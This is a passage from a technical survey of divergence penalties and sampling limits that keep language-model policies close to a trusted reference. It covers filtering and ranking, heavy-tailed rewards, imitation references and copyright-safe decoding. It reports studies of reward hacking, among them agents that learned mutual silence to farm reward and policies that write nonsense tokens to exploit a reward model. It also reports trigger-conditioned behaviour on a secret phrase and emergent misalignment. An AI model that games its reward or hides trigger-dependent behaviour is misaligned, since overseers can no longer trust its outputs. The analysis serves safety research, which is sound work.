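In terms of the likelihood ratio L, the objective is, up to a constant, the average under p of L·r − (β/2)·L². The ratios can't be negative and must average 1 under p. To enforce the average, subtract λ·L for some number λ, then maximise separately for each output. The derivative r − λ − β·L is zero at L = (r − λ)/β. If that is negative, the best allowed value is L = 0. The solution is

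π(y) = p(y)·max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β),

with λ set so that the probabilities sum to one. Outputs scoring below λ disappear, and above λ the ratio grows in a straight line with the score. Under a KL penalty it grows exponentially.

Huang and colleagues call this pessimism, because the penalty allows for how wrong the scores could be. A policy's true reward is at least its average score minus √((1 + χ²)·ε²). Because 2xy ≤ x² + y², the subtracted term is at most (β/2)·(1 + χ²) + ε²/(2β). Maximising the penalised objective therefore maximises a lower bound on the true reward.

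The straight line also limits how much more likely the policy can make a rare harm. If scores span a range R, no ratio under the chi-squared policy exceeds 1 + R/β, whereas a KL penalty with weight β allows ratios up to exp(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 11 and about 22,000. In the disk-space example, the chi-squared policy with β = 0.21 has an average score of 2.07 and deletes the backups 7% of the time. A KL-penalised policy with the same average score deletes them 17% of the time.

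The sampler works in three steps:

1. Draw N outputs from the reference, score them, and find the λ for which max(0, (r − λ)/β) averages 1 over the sample.
2. Go through N reference drafts, accepting each with probability equal to its estimated ratio divided by the largest possible ratio, (R_max − λ)/β, where R_max is the highest possible score.
3. Return the first accepted draft, or one extra reference draft if none is accepted.

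This needs a number of drafts proportional to R/β, up to a logarithmic factor, while rejection sampling from the KL-penalised policy can need a number that grows exponentially with R/β.

More drafts don't make the result worse because β, not N, sets how far the policy moves. Once N is large enough, extra drafts only bring the program closer to the same fixed policy. The loss is at most a constant times

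√(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β,

which doesn't depend on N. With β = ε/√C, all three terms equal √(C·ε²), which matches the lower limit for any method up to a constant factor. A developer rarely knows ε or C, so in practice β needs tuning. True reward can still drop somewhat as N grows if it started above the guaranteed level, but it can't fall below that level.

Huang and colleagues tested the pessimistic sampler on mathematics and chemistry questions with four reward models and up to 8,192 drafts. On grade-school mathematics with the Mistral-7B language model and the weakest reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 12% relative to the reference, while the pessimistic sampler raised it by 4%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 64% and the pessimistic sampler raised it by 53%.

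The comparison somewhat favors the pessimistic sampler, because Huang and colleagues report its results at the best β but fix n at 8,192 for best-of-n. They expected small differences on most of these tasks because each answer is either right or wrong. The ideal policy therefore spreads its probability over the correct answers, raising each one's probability by the same factor, and best-of-n is already close to optimal in this case.

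### The same penalty in reinforcement learning

An agent that acts over many steps can drift far from its reference even if each of its choices looks ordinary, because small changes in behaviour can lead to unfamiliar situations. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore compare occupancy measures, the distributions of situations and actions that two policies produce over a whole run. They prove that optimising a proxy with a penalty on the chi-squared divergence between these distributions improves the true reward.

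The argument starts from a proxy whose scores have a positive correlation ρ with true reward over the reference's behaviour. Express both rewards in standard deviations under the reference. The proxy is then ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. The policy can raise the average of that remainder by at most √χ², so

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²))/ρ.

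With ρ = 0.8 and χ² = 1, any policy whose proxy reward is more than 0.6 standard deviations above the reference's is truly better than the reference. A policy at this distance can gain at most one standard deviation on the proxy, and a gain that large guarantees a true gain of half a standard deviation.

In experiments with proxy rewards that agents can exploit, penalising the distance between the occupancy measures of the trained and trusted policies gave a higher true reward in every environment tested than penalising differences between their individual choices. Chi-squared penalties were less sensitive to the choice of weight than KL penalties, and often gave a higher true reward. A network estimated the divergence by learning to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. This estimate can be wrong, so an agent trained this way has no certified ratio cap.

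### Filtering for safety, then ranking

Many systems run a safety filter before they rank outputs, and the filter makes mistakes as well. Wachi and colleagues study this combination for best-of-n. The program draws n drafts, discards those that a learned safety model rejects, and returns the highest-scoring draft that remains. If none remains, it abstains. Unsafe outputs can still pass the filter, and their share of the outputs that pass is called contamination. Ranking can then increase that share, which is called amplification.

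Whether ranking amplifies the contamination depends on the highest scores. Let S(t) be the probability that a reference draft is safe, passes the filter and scores above t. Let U(t) be the same probability for an unsafe draft. If no safe passing draft scores above t and at least one unsafe one does, the program returns something unsafe. So for every t,

chance of an unsafe output ≥ (1 − S(t))ⁿ − (1 − S(t) − U(t))ⁿ.

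Suppose the threshold t rises with n so that the expected number of safe drafts above it, n·S(t), tends to zero while the expected number of unsafe ones, n·U(t), grows without limit. The chance of an unsafe output then tends to 1. For example, if 1% of drafts are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe draft, the chance of an unsafe output is at least 63% at n = 100 and 99% at n = 500.

A filter and a reward model can both be accurate on average and still let an unsafe output be selected. Wachi and colleagues construct a case with two possible outputs, one of them unsafe, in which the average errors of both the filter and the reward model shrink to zero as the unsafe output's probability approaches zero. If that probability is one in 10,000, selecting from about 30,000 drafts still gives an unsafe result 95% of the time. This is consistent with the ratio cap of n, since a cap of 30,000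 allows a one-in-10,000 harm to become certain.

In their toy experiment, 39% of the reference's drafts are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter correctly rejects the other 60%. Safe drafts that pass have a true reward of 0.8, and unsafe drafts that pass have a true reward of 0.2. The reward model's random errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe drafts and 1.0 for unsafe ones, so the very highest scores mostly belong to unsafe drafts. Among runs that returned an output, the unsafe rate rose from 0.023 at n = 1 to 0.9996 at n = 8,192, while the average true reward fell from 0.786 to 0.200. When the errors had the same spread for both groups, the unsafe rate dropped to zero by n = 32.

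Wachi and colleagues then applied the chi-squared sampler to the filtered drafts, with scores clipped to the range 0 to 4. At β = 1, the unsafe rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% for every n. With contamination at 2.5%, the chi-squared event bound guarantees only a rate below about 34%, while the ratio cap of 1 + R/β = 5 gives a tighter limit of 12.5%. At β = 0.02, the penalty is too weak to help much, and the unsafe rate reached 15% at n = 8,192.

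The language-model experiment used 714 prompts from collections of harmful requests. For each prompt, Wachi and colleagues drew 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, filtered them with Meta's Llama Guard 3 and ranked them with an open reward model called Beaver. They used a separate classifier's labels as the ground truth for which responses were unsafe. The percentage of returned responses that were unsafe rose from 9.1% at n = 1 to 13.4% at n = 256.

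Most of the unsafe results at n = 256 came from ranking. All the passing drafts were unsafe in only 1.6% of cases. In another 11.7%, the program had a safe draft available but chose an unsafe one that scored higher. With ShieldGemma, a different safety filter, the unsafe rate rose from 12.1% to 14.8%, again because of ranking.

Replacing Beaver with another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, reversed the trend. With the same drafts, filter decisions and safety labels, the unsafe rate fell to 6.8% at n = 256. Among drafts that passed the filter, unsafe ones were more likely than safe ones to get a very high score from Beaver, but less likely to get one from Skywork.

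These effects are much smaller than in the toy experiment, where the reward model's errors were built to favour unsafe drafts. The fall under Skywork may not hold for larger n, because a few unsafe drafts with extreme scores could win once the program draws enough candidates. The theory assumes independent drafts and a single round of filtering. Wachi and colleagues suspect that agents and search methods, which use the scores to steer generation, could amplify the filter's errors more.

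### Errors already in the filtered reference

With Skywork, 8.7% of the chi-squared sampler's outputs were unsafe at n = 256, compared with 6.8% for ordinary best-of-n. The chi-squared event bound limits how far the unsafe rate can move from the contamination in either direction, and when χ² is zero the two are equal. The bound therefore limits how much a good reward model can lower the unsafe rate as well as how much a bad one can raise it.

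A divergence limit can restrict how much a policy amplifies unsafe outputs, but it can't remove the ones already in the trusted distribution. Reducing the unsafe rate from 9.1% to 1% requires a chi-squared divergence of only about 0.08, but the score used for selection must correctly identify which outputs to avoid. Within the same limit, a misleading score could raise the rate to 17%.

The filter's purpose is to remove contamination. In the toy experiment, 61% of the reference's drafts were unsafe, compared with 2.5% of the drafts that passed the filter. This was a far larger improvement than any limit on selection achieved. Wachi and colleagues show that contamination is at most the filter's average squared error divided by b²·q, where b is the safety score a draft needs to pass and q is the fraction of drafts that pass. For the toy filter, this bound is 4.1%. Calculating it requires true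 safety labels for a sample of the reference's drafts. If some unsafe outputs look harmless to every available judge, as a program with a hidden security flaw might, those outputs will be labeled safe too.

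## When a KL penalty fails to prevent bad behaviour

The KL event bound describes the worst policy within a KL budget, which training may never produce. Researchers have studied three situations where optimising a reward can produce a bad policy despite a KL penalty: the reward model vastly overrates a few outputs, the reference model only imitates the people whose behaviour it is meant to represent, or users send prompts on which nobody limited the divergence.

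### Rare outputs with enormous scores

Suppose a reward model's scores have no upper limit, and the reference's outputs score above t with probability 1/t² for every t of at least 1. The average score is then 2. Now take a policy that follows the reference 99.9% of the time and otherwise returns an output that scores above one million. Under the reference, such outputs have a total probability of 10⁻¹². The average score rises by at least 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, and the KL divergence is

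0.001·ln(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999·ln 0.999 ≈ 0.020 nats.

(Scores above t average 2t in this example, so the gain is really about 2,000.) The same gain gets cheaper as t rises:

| Score threshold t | Reference probability above t | Policy's probability above t | Gain in average score | KL divergence (nats) | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹ | at least 1,000 | 1.5 | 10⁷ |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻³ | at least 1,000 | 0.020 | 10⁹ |
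| 10⁸ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | at least 1,000 | 0.00024 | 10¹¹ |

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if a score is heavy-tailed and has a finite average, some policy can reach any target average score within any KL limit, however small. A score is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The proof moves probability c/t to outputs that score above t. This raises the average score by about c and adds KL divergence of at most about c/t times the logarithm of 1/P(score > t). For a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the added divergence falls to zero as t increases. For an exponential tail, it grows as fast as t, and raising the average score by 1,000 requires about 1,000 nats of KL divergence.

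The usual formula for the optimal policy, which reweights the reference probabilities by exp(r/β), also fails when the score r is heavy-tailed. The average of exp(r/β) under the reference is then infinite for every penalty strength β, so the reweighted probabilities can't be rescaled to sum to one and the penalised objective has no maximum.

If the enormous scores are errors, the policy gains almost nothing of real value, because nearly all its outputs still come from the reference. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The name is a little misleading, since the theorem describes a proxy reward that becomes very large while true value stays the same. This becomes a safety problem if the overrated outputs are also harmful. In the example, a one-in-a-trillion harm would then happen once in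 every thousand outputs.

### What a ratio cap changes

This construction makes the top outputs a billion times as likely as the reference does, so a ratio cap blocks it. With a cap of B = 16, the outputs scoring above one million have a total probability of at most 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹. Under a cap of B, the quantilizer with q = 1/B achieves the highest possible average score, which in this example is 2√B, or 8 for B = 16. A policy would need a cap of about 250,000 to raise the average score by 1,000.

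The cap doesn't make the score any more useful, though. Kwa and colleagues also study a quantilizer, a policy that samples from the reference's outputs above a score threshold. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value returns to the reference's level as the threshold rises. A very strict quantilizer would select almost entirely for error, and the developer would have accepted a looser cap without raising the average true value.

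Limiting Rényi divergence is a compromise. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that a limit on Rényi divergence of any order above 1 also limits the gain in average score if the probability of a score above x falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to scaling, for some positive θ. These tails can be heavy when θ is below 1. The 1/t² tail in the example is even heavier and needs an order above 2, by Hölder's inequality.

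The best policy within a Rényi budget of order α has the form

π(y) ∝ p(y)·max(0, r(y) − λ)^(1/(α−1)),

for some threshold λ. At order 2 this is the chi-squared policy. As the order grows, the exponent shrinks to zero, every output above the threshold gets the same ratio, and the policy becomes a quantilizer.

### Light-tailed errors, and whether real reward models have them

Kwa and colleagues also prove a positive result. Write the score as true value plus error, and suppose that the two are independent and light-tailed and that true value has no upper limit. As β shrinks, the optimal KL-penalised policy then achieves an average true value as high as one likes. The reason is that exp((value + error)/β) is a product of one factor for the value and one for the error. With independence, the policy reweights each separately, and true value rises as if the score had no error. For example, if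 both are standard normal, β = 0.5 raises the average score by 4 and the true value by 2, at a cost of 4 nats. (The tails have to shrink faster than every exponential, as normal tails do. With an exponential tail, the optimum stops existing once β is small enough.)

Independence is a strong assumption, and it is not enough for errors to average zero at every level of true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example where true value is standard normal and the score has a normal error with standard deviation 2 when true value lies between −1 and 1, and no error otherwise. Nearly all the highest scores then belong to mediocre outputs with large errors. As selection gets stronger, the average true value levels off at 1. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but selection still favours the mediocre outputs with true value near 1. They suspect that similar dependence between error and true value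 explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall even though reward models appear to have light tails.

The evidence for light tails comes from two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. Kwa and colleagues used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores for Llama's text were close to normally distributed. Starling's scores for random tokens didn't clearly show whether the tail was light, but random tokens are a poor reference policy.

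Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for token sequences with high scores, because a sample of 16,000 provides little information about outputs with a probability of 10⁻¹². The best sequence scored only 1.9 points above Llama's average, and its log-probability was about −1,340. A policy that returned it 1% of the time would add 13.4 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02 points. The search covered a tiny part of the space, and the researchers don't rule out heavier tails elsewhere.

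Training would also have to find the overrated outputs. Two million draws from the reference, as many as Ziegler and colleagues used in one experiment, have a two-in-a-million chance of including an output from the top 10⁻¹². Training could still approach such outputs gradually if each step towards them raised the score. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary penalty, training would more likely end with a large reward and a large KL divergence than with a tiny divergence. They are more worried about runs that steer towards a fixed KL target. Such a run can make its overrated outputs more extreme with little extra KL divergence, and if it has to give something up, it loses least by letting the quality of its other outputs fall.

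Zhang and colleagues had to create heavy tails to study them. In one experiment, they raised a small reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping the signs, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the result. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it mostly rose and levelled off. In another experiment, a policy learned to write nonsensical token sequences that exploited flaws in an unaltered 8-billion-parameter reward model. An independent score again rose and fell with a KL penalty, but levelled off with Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4.

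All these runs used β = 1, and Rényi divergence never decreases with its order, so the higher-order penalties were at least as large as the KL penalty for any given policy. That may explain some of the stability. Zhang and colleagues say that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. Researchers have proved that the heavy-tail failure can happen and have produced it with altered scores and deliberate attacks, but there is little sign of it in ordinary training.

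A developer can also rule out this failure by bounding the score. Kwa and colleagues warn that bounding can introduce a new error, since a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to avoid huge losses. Bounded scores don't prevent reward hacking either. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, an automatic checker gives only 0 or 1, and training can still raise the share of accepted answers that are wrong. This happens when the weight changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones favour accepted wrong answers even more. The paper proves that no correction based only on the checker's verdicts and the training record, including a KL penalty, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. It proposes auditing a sample of accepted answers for correctness.

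### A reference that only imitates the trusted person

Developers seldom have the trusted policy itself, so they measure closeness to a model trained to predict what trusted people would do. The event bounds still hold relative to that model, but it may be far more likely to do harm than the people it imitates.

Training an imitator reduces KL(person‖imitator), which is the wrong direction for safety. If an engineer never deletes backups and the imitator does so 1% of the time, KL(engineer‖imitator) is only about 0.01 nats. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from the imitator, but KL(policy‖engineer) is infinite. Cohen and colleagues use a similar example to show that KL(policy‖person) can be large even when KL(person‖imitator) and KL(policy‖imitator) are both small.

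Their main theorem explains why the imitator's mistakes could be easy to exploit. It concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how the person acts. Each hypothesis is a program, and its initial weight halves with every extra bit of length. As the imitator watches the person, hypotheses that predict well gain weight. Now consider an event that is simple to describe and has never happened before:

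1. Take any hypothesis that predicts the person well, and add an instruction to pursue the highest score once the event has happened.
2. The new program is longer by some number of bits, Δ, so its initial weight is 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
3. Until the event happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes their relative weight.
4. When it does happen, the imitator still gives score-seeking behaviour at least a 2^(−Δ) share of its probability. A policy that switches to this behaviour pays at most Δ bits of KL divergence in total, however long it continues.

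The imitator's prediction is reasonable, because its training data doesn't show the person in the new situation and so can't rule out a simple change of behaviour. Even if the real person would never act that way, this doesn't stop the policy from doing so. More training data helps very little, because it only makes the simplest new events familiar. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

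Suppose Δ is 30 bits, or 20.8 nats, and the imitator gives the switch exactly the minimum probability. A KL budget of 21 nats lets the policy switch every time, and a budget of one nat lets it switch about 6% of the time. A ratio cap of 16 over the whole run would limit the chance of switching to about 1.5 in 100 million. A total-variation limit is much worse than a KL limit. Cohen and colleagues show that under it, only the actions that maximise the score become more likely, even when the reference is the trusted person.

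No real system can run the ideal imitator, so the idea was tested on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. After each student reply, a separate model rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that rating was the agent's reward. The conversation ended at 256 tokens. Mixtral was also the agent's reference model.

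With a constant KL penalty per token, the agent either found a strategy with so much reward that the penalty no longer mattered, or learned nothing because the penalty was too large. Cohen and colleagues instead built a network that can't exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, and trained agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

The agents with a KL budget of 20 nats learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so the agent could collect many half-points in one conversation if both sides stayed silent. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing added almost nothing to the KL divergence. The agents with 10 nats did the same with less success. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it preferred plain Mixtral's teaching to that of the 20-nat agents 89%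 of the time and to that of the 10-nat agents 85% of the time.

In longer conversations, the silences were about as frequent for the 10-nat agents and more frequent for the 20-nat agents, even though the average KL divergence per token was lower. A developer who monitors the per-token figure could therefore miss a complete change in behaviour.

Cohen and colleagues argue that real teachers would behave this way in fewer than one in 22,000 conversations (e¹⁰ is about 22,000), so the agents must be further from human behaviour than from Mixtral. Their guess is plausible, but they didn't measure how often real teachers do this. They also concede that silence doesn't owe its simplicity to maximising reward, as the theorem's strategy does, so the experiment supports only part of the argument. Every language model used as a reference is a learned predictor, so the condition for this failure is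 nearly always present, though the only harm the experiment demonstrated was a teacher being rude.

### Acting only as the person certainly might

The alternative that Cohen and colleagues propose is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps every hypothesis that is still reasonably plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. The leftover probability goes to asking a person for help. In the following example, three hypotheses about an engineer remain plausible:

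| Action | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Hypothesis C | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before deleting | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Deletes temporary files | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Deletes the backups | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Asks for help | – | – | – | 0.10 |

If one of the hypotheses is true, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the engineer does. A policy's likelihood ratio against the imitator is then at least as large as its ratio against the engineer, so any KL limit or ratio cap relative to the imitator also holds relative to the engineer. If the engineer would never delete the backups, no policy at a finite divergence from the imitator can delete them. If the bar for plausibility is low enough and the imitator considered the true hypothesis from the start, that hypothesis stays in the set at every step with high probability.

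Nobody knows how to compute this for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might replace the set of hypotheses, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every relevant possibility. If the models all share a blind spot, the lowest of their probabilities is still too high.

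The method also needs someone to answer the requests for help. The available theorem states that the cubes of the help-request probabilities have a finite sum over all time, so the probability could fall as slowly as t^(−0.4), for instance, which would mean about 6,600 requests in the first million steps. When the hypotheses disagree completely, the agent can't act at all. An agent that must stay near human behaviour also can't do some of what a more capable system could, and Cohen and colleagues accept this limit to avoid catastrophe.

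### KL measured on the wrong prompts

The KL divergence between two policies is measured on a single prompt or averaged over a set of prompts. If the average over the training prompts is K, the divergence on a type of request that makes up a fraction w of them can be as high as K/w. With an average of 0.1 nats, the divergence on a request that appears once in 1,000 prompts could be 100 nats. The average places no limit on the divergence for requests that never appear. A model could match its reference exactly on every training prompt, giving a measured KL divergence of zero, and still do something entirely different when it sees a secret phrase absent from those prompts.

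Latif and colleagues trained a model with a safety system prompt and tested it without one. They approximate the KL divergence for small weight changes and show that changes with little effect on the outputs for the training prompts incur almost no KL penalty, however large they are. Those same changes may greatly affect the outputs for other prompts.

In the run, the logged KL estimate stayed below about 0.002 nats per token on average. Responses were around 770 tokens long, so the divergence for a whole response could be about 1.5 nats. Even with the right prompts and an accurate estimate, Pinsker's inequality would then allow the unsafe rate to change by more than 80 percentage points. The measured rate on harmful requests without the system prompt barely changed, from 15.4% before training to 15.2% after. The study therefore shows that the guarantee was missing, but not that the mismatch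 did any harm.

Their other measurements show how much the context can matter. Turning on Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model reasons before it answers, raised the rate of unsafe answers in the 1.7-billion-parameter version from 32% to 41%, even though the weights were the same. If a developer had checked a KL limit only with thinking turned off, the check would have given no information about the riskier mode.

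One response is to limit how far the weights move, which doesn't depend on any prompts. Latif and colleagues did this in a different training method, by pulling the weights back towards their starting values at every step. The unsafe rate was 9.9% with the pull and 13.8% without it. But to get a limit on harm from a limit on weights, we need to know how fast the unsafe rate can change as the weights move, and Latif and colleagues have no estimate of that.

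### How well KL on one task predicts behaviour on others

A KL limit on the training prompts can still help on other prompts, because all of a model's behaviour depends on the same weights. *RL's Razor* (2025) examined how much models forget earlier abilities when they learn a new task. The KL divergence on the new task's prompts predicted the decline in performance on other tasks, with an R² of 0.96 according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a much weaker correlation of 0.52 (an R² of 0.27) across its own models and datasets, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes both studies as measuring forward KL, so the results are better evidence about lost abilities than about new harms.

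Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested harmful behaviour directly in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Adding a KL penalty towards the original model, calculated only on the narrow training data, was quite effective at preventing the wider misbehaviour. This is the best evidence that the penalty affects behaviour beyond the prompts on which it is measured.

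The penalty also stopped models from learning the narrow behaviour and interfered with a harmless arithmetic task that required answers unlike the original model's, so part of its success may come from preventing learning in general. Kaczér and colleagues also cite a finding that a little further training without the penalty brings the broad misalignment back. They got the best overall results by mixing in ordinary training examples to which a misaligned model assigns much lower probability than an aligned one does.

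### Released models often have no KL limit to fail

Released models provide little direct evidence about any of these failures, partly because many developers, including DAPO's, no longer impose a KL penalty. *ARMOR* (2026), however, still calls it the standard defence against over-optimisation. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, was trained without the penalty because the reference model and the model in training didn't both fit in the memory of the two processors used. As the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in *Olmo 3* (2025) was trained, its divergence from the reference grew gradually as the reward rose.

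## Holding a stronger model near a safer one while it generates

A developer with two models can generate text with the stronger one while a sampling rule keeps its output distribution close to that of the safer one. The stronger model then replaces the proxy reward. The limit applies to every prompt users send, unlike a training penalty. Researchers have developed this idea mainly to stop language models from copying copyrighted text.

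### Near access-freeness

To define near access-freeness, Vyas and colleagues choose a safe model, safe_C, for each copyrighted work C. The training data of safe_C did not include C. A model π is k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every work C,

D(π ‖ safe_C) ≤ k,

where D is either max-divergence or KL divergence. The definition follows the structure of US copyright law, under which a copyright holder has to show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. Two poets who independently write the same poem both own their copies, so accidental similarity is allowed.

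A divergence limit suits copyright because a model that has never seen a long passage almost never reproduces it. If the safe model's loss on unfamiliar text is 3.2 nats per token, roughly what Vyas and colleagues' larger language models achieved on web text, it produces a particular 200-token passage with probability e⁻⁶⁴⁰, or about 10⁻²⁷⁸. Even a policy that makes the passage e³⁰⁰ times as likely produces it with a probability of only about 10⁻¹⁴⁸. Few other harmful outputs are this unlikely under a safe model. Small leaks also matter less for copyright, which does not protect names and short phrases, than for privacy, where a few bits can reveal a diagnosis.

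The argument fails if the user puts the passage in the prompt and asks for a copy. The safe model would copy it too, so the limit doesn't prevent copying. Vyas and colleagues accept this and compare it to pasting text into a word processor, where nobody would blame the software for the copy.

### Two models trained on separate data

Training a separate safe model for every copyrighted work would take far too much compute. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training data in two and train one model on each part, giving p₁ and p₂. If each work appears in only one part, the model trained on the other part is safe for it. If a work can appear in up to m training examples, m + 1 parts are enough. The task is then to build a policy that stays close to both models.

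Their first algorithm, CP-Δ, combines the two distributions directly:

- For max-divergence, π(y) = min(p₁(y), p₂(y))/Z.
- For KL divergence, π(y) = √(p₁(y)·p₂(y))/Z.

In each case Z rescales the probabilities to sum to one. In the first version, Z equals 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance between p₁ and p₂. The minimum is never larger than either probability, so no likelihood ratio can exceed 1/Z. In the second version, the KL divergences from p₁ and p₂ add up to 2·ln(1/Z), so neither can be larger than that.

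Suppose two models each output a different memorised text half the time and otherwise sample from the same distribution, which never produces either text. Both versions of CP-Δ then return that shared distribution, with a ratio cap of 2, and give both memorised texts probability zero.

The second algorithm, CP-k, can start from a model s trained on all the data. It draws an output y from s, accepts it if ln(s(y)/p₁(y)) and ln(s(y)/p₂(y)) are both at most k, and otherwise draws again. If a fraction ν of draws pass, CP-k outputs each acceptable y with probability s(y)/ν, which is at most exp(k)/ν times its probability under either safe model. The distribution of accepted outputs has a total variation distance of at most 1 − ν from s, and CP-k needs 1/ν draws on average.

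The developer chooses k but not ν, which varies with the prompt. If only one draw in 1,000 passes, the guarantee loosens by 6.9 nats, and if none can pass, the program never stops.

Vyas and colleagues tested CP-k on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. To stand in for copyrighted works, they added two images to the training set, each copied many times, so that the copies made up about 2% of the set. With k at 500 bits (347 nats), the filter rejected 3.5% of outputs, and none of 2,000 images from the filtered model matched either added image. The log-ratios of copies and ordinary images formed two separate groups, so a single threshold could divide them.

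The proven limit is much weaker than this result, since it allows an image to become up to 2⁵⁰¹ times as likely as under the safe model. Vyas and colleagues estimate that a safe model produces any particular image with a probability of around 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, so the probability of an exact copy would still be below 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰. They give no such estimate for close imitations.

They also applied CP-Δ to language models one token at a time, because computing Z for whole texts is impractical. The combined models predicted text slightly better than the originals. For the larger pair, the average max-divergence per token was 7% of the average entropy, a measure of how unpredictable each token is, and the average KL divergence was 1.7%. If every token had the average divergence and entropy, the chance of copying a passage would fall exponentially with its length.

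### Keeping account of the text so far

Memorised passages behave differently from average text. Suppose p₁ has memorised a passage and gives each next token a probability of 0.9999, while p₂ was not trained on it and gives that token 0.3. If there is only one alternative token, the geometric mean gives the memorised token a probability of 98.5%. The combined model then recites 100 tokens of the passage with a probability of 22%, compared with about 10⁻⁵³ for p₂. Each token adds 1.1 nats of KL divergence from p₂, with no upper limit on the total.

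Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024) correct this in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* with CP-Fuse, which takes the whole text so far into account. At each token, it chooses the distribution that minimises the larger of two accumulated log-ratios, one for each model. The solution is again a product of powers of p₁ and p₂, but the powers change from token to token. If the text so far is more likely under p₁, the next distribution either makes the two models' log-probabilities equal on average or equals p₂. CP-Fuse therefore soon stops relying on p₁ to continue a passage that only p₁ has memorised.

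Abad and colleagues deliberately overtrained pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each model on its own 3,000 examples, until the models recited those examples. They then measured the longest exact match, in characters, between each output and the training text, and averaged it over the worst 5% of outputs.

| Task (first half of the data) | Overtrained model | Token-wise CP-Δ | CP-Fuse |
|---|---|---|---|
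| Python programs | 1,470 | 273 | 70 |
| Abstracts of mathematics papers | 1,398 | 342 | 56 |
| Short stories | 1,316 | 37 | 28 |

The reduction is more than 25-fold on the two text tasks and about 21-fold on the Python programs, although Abad and colleagues describe it simply as more than 25-fold. The combined models solved 47% of one set of programming problems, compared with 42% and 43% for the overtrained models, and wrote equally fluent stories.

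CP-Fuse needs every protected text to be absent from at least one model's training data, which few developers can arrange for models they download. It also has no adjustable limit. It makes the divergence as small as it can at each step, so a developer can't choose the guarantee in advance. (Consensus sampling, which also relies on agreement among models, allows for not knowing which of them are safe.)

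### Anchored Decoding

If the developer knows which model is safe, the method can be simpler. Anchored Decoding (He et al.) uses a safe model p, trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, and a strong model s, which may have memorised protected books. Ideally, the policy π would be the distribution over whole outputs that is closest to s, subject to KL(π‖p) ≤ K. There are too many possible outputs to solve this problem directly, so Anchored Decoding solves a small version of it at every token.

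At token t, the program has a budget k_t and looks for the next-token distribution that minimises KL(π‖s) while keeping KL(π‖p) ≤ k_t. To solve this, attach a multiplier λ ≥ 0 to the limit and set the derivative for each word w to zero:

ln(π(w)/s(w)) + λ·ln(π(w)/p(w)) = constant.

Collecting the terms in ln π(w) and writing θ for 1/(1 + λ) gives

π(w) ∝ p(w)^(1−θ) · s(w)^θ,

a weighted geometric mean of the two models. At θ = 0 it is the safe model and at θ = 1 the strong one. The divergence from p rises steadily with θ, so the program can quickly find the value that uses exactly k_t. If the strong model is already within budget, the program uses it unchanged. This is also the KL-penalised policy from earlier, with ln(s(w)/p(w)) as the reward and β = 1/θ.

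Suppose the prompt is the opening sentence of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* without its last word, and only three words can come next. The strong model has memorised the novel and the safe model has not. The last two columns show the max-divergence variant.

| Next word | Safe p | Strong s | KL limit 0.5 | KL limit 1.5 | Max-divergence limit 0.5 | Max-divergence limit 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
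| twelve | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.511 | 0.328 | 0.774 | 0.728 |
| noon | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.219 | 0.119 | 0.193 | 0.182 |
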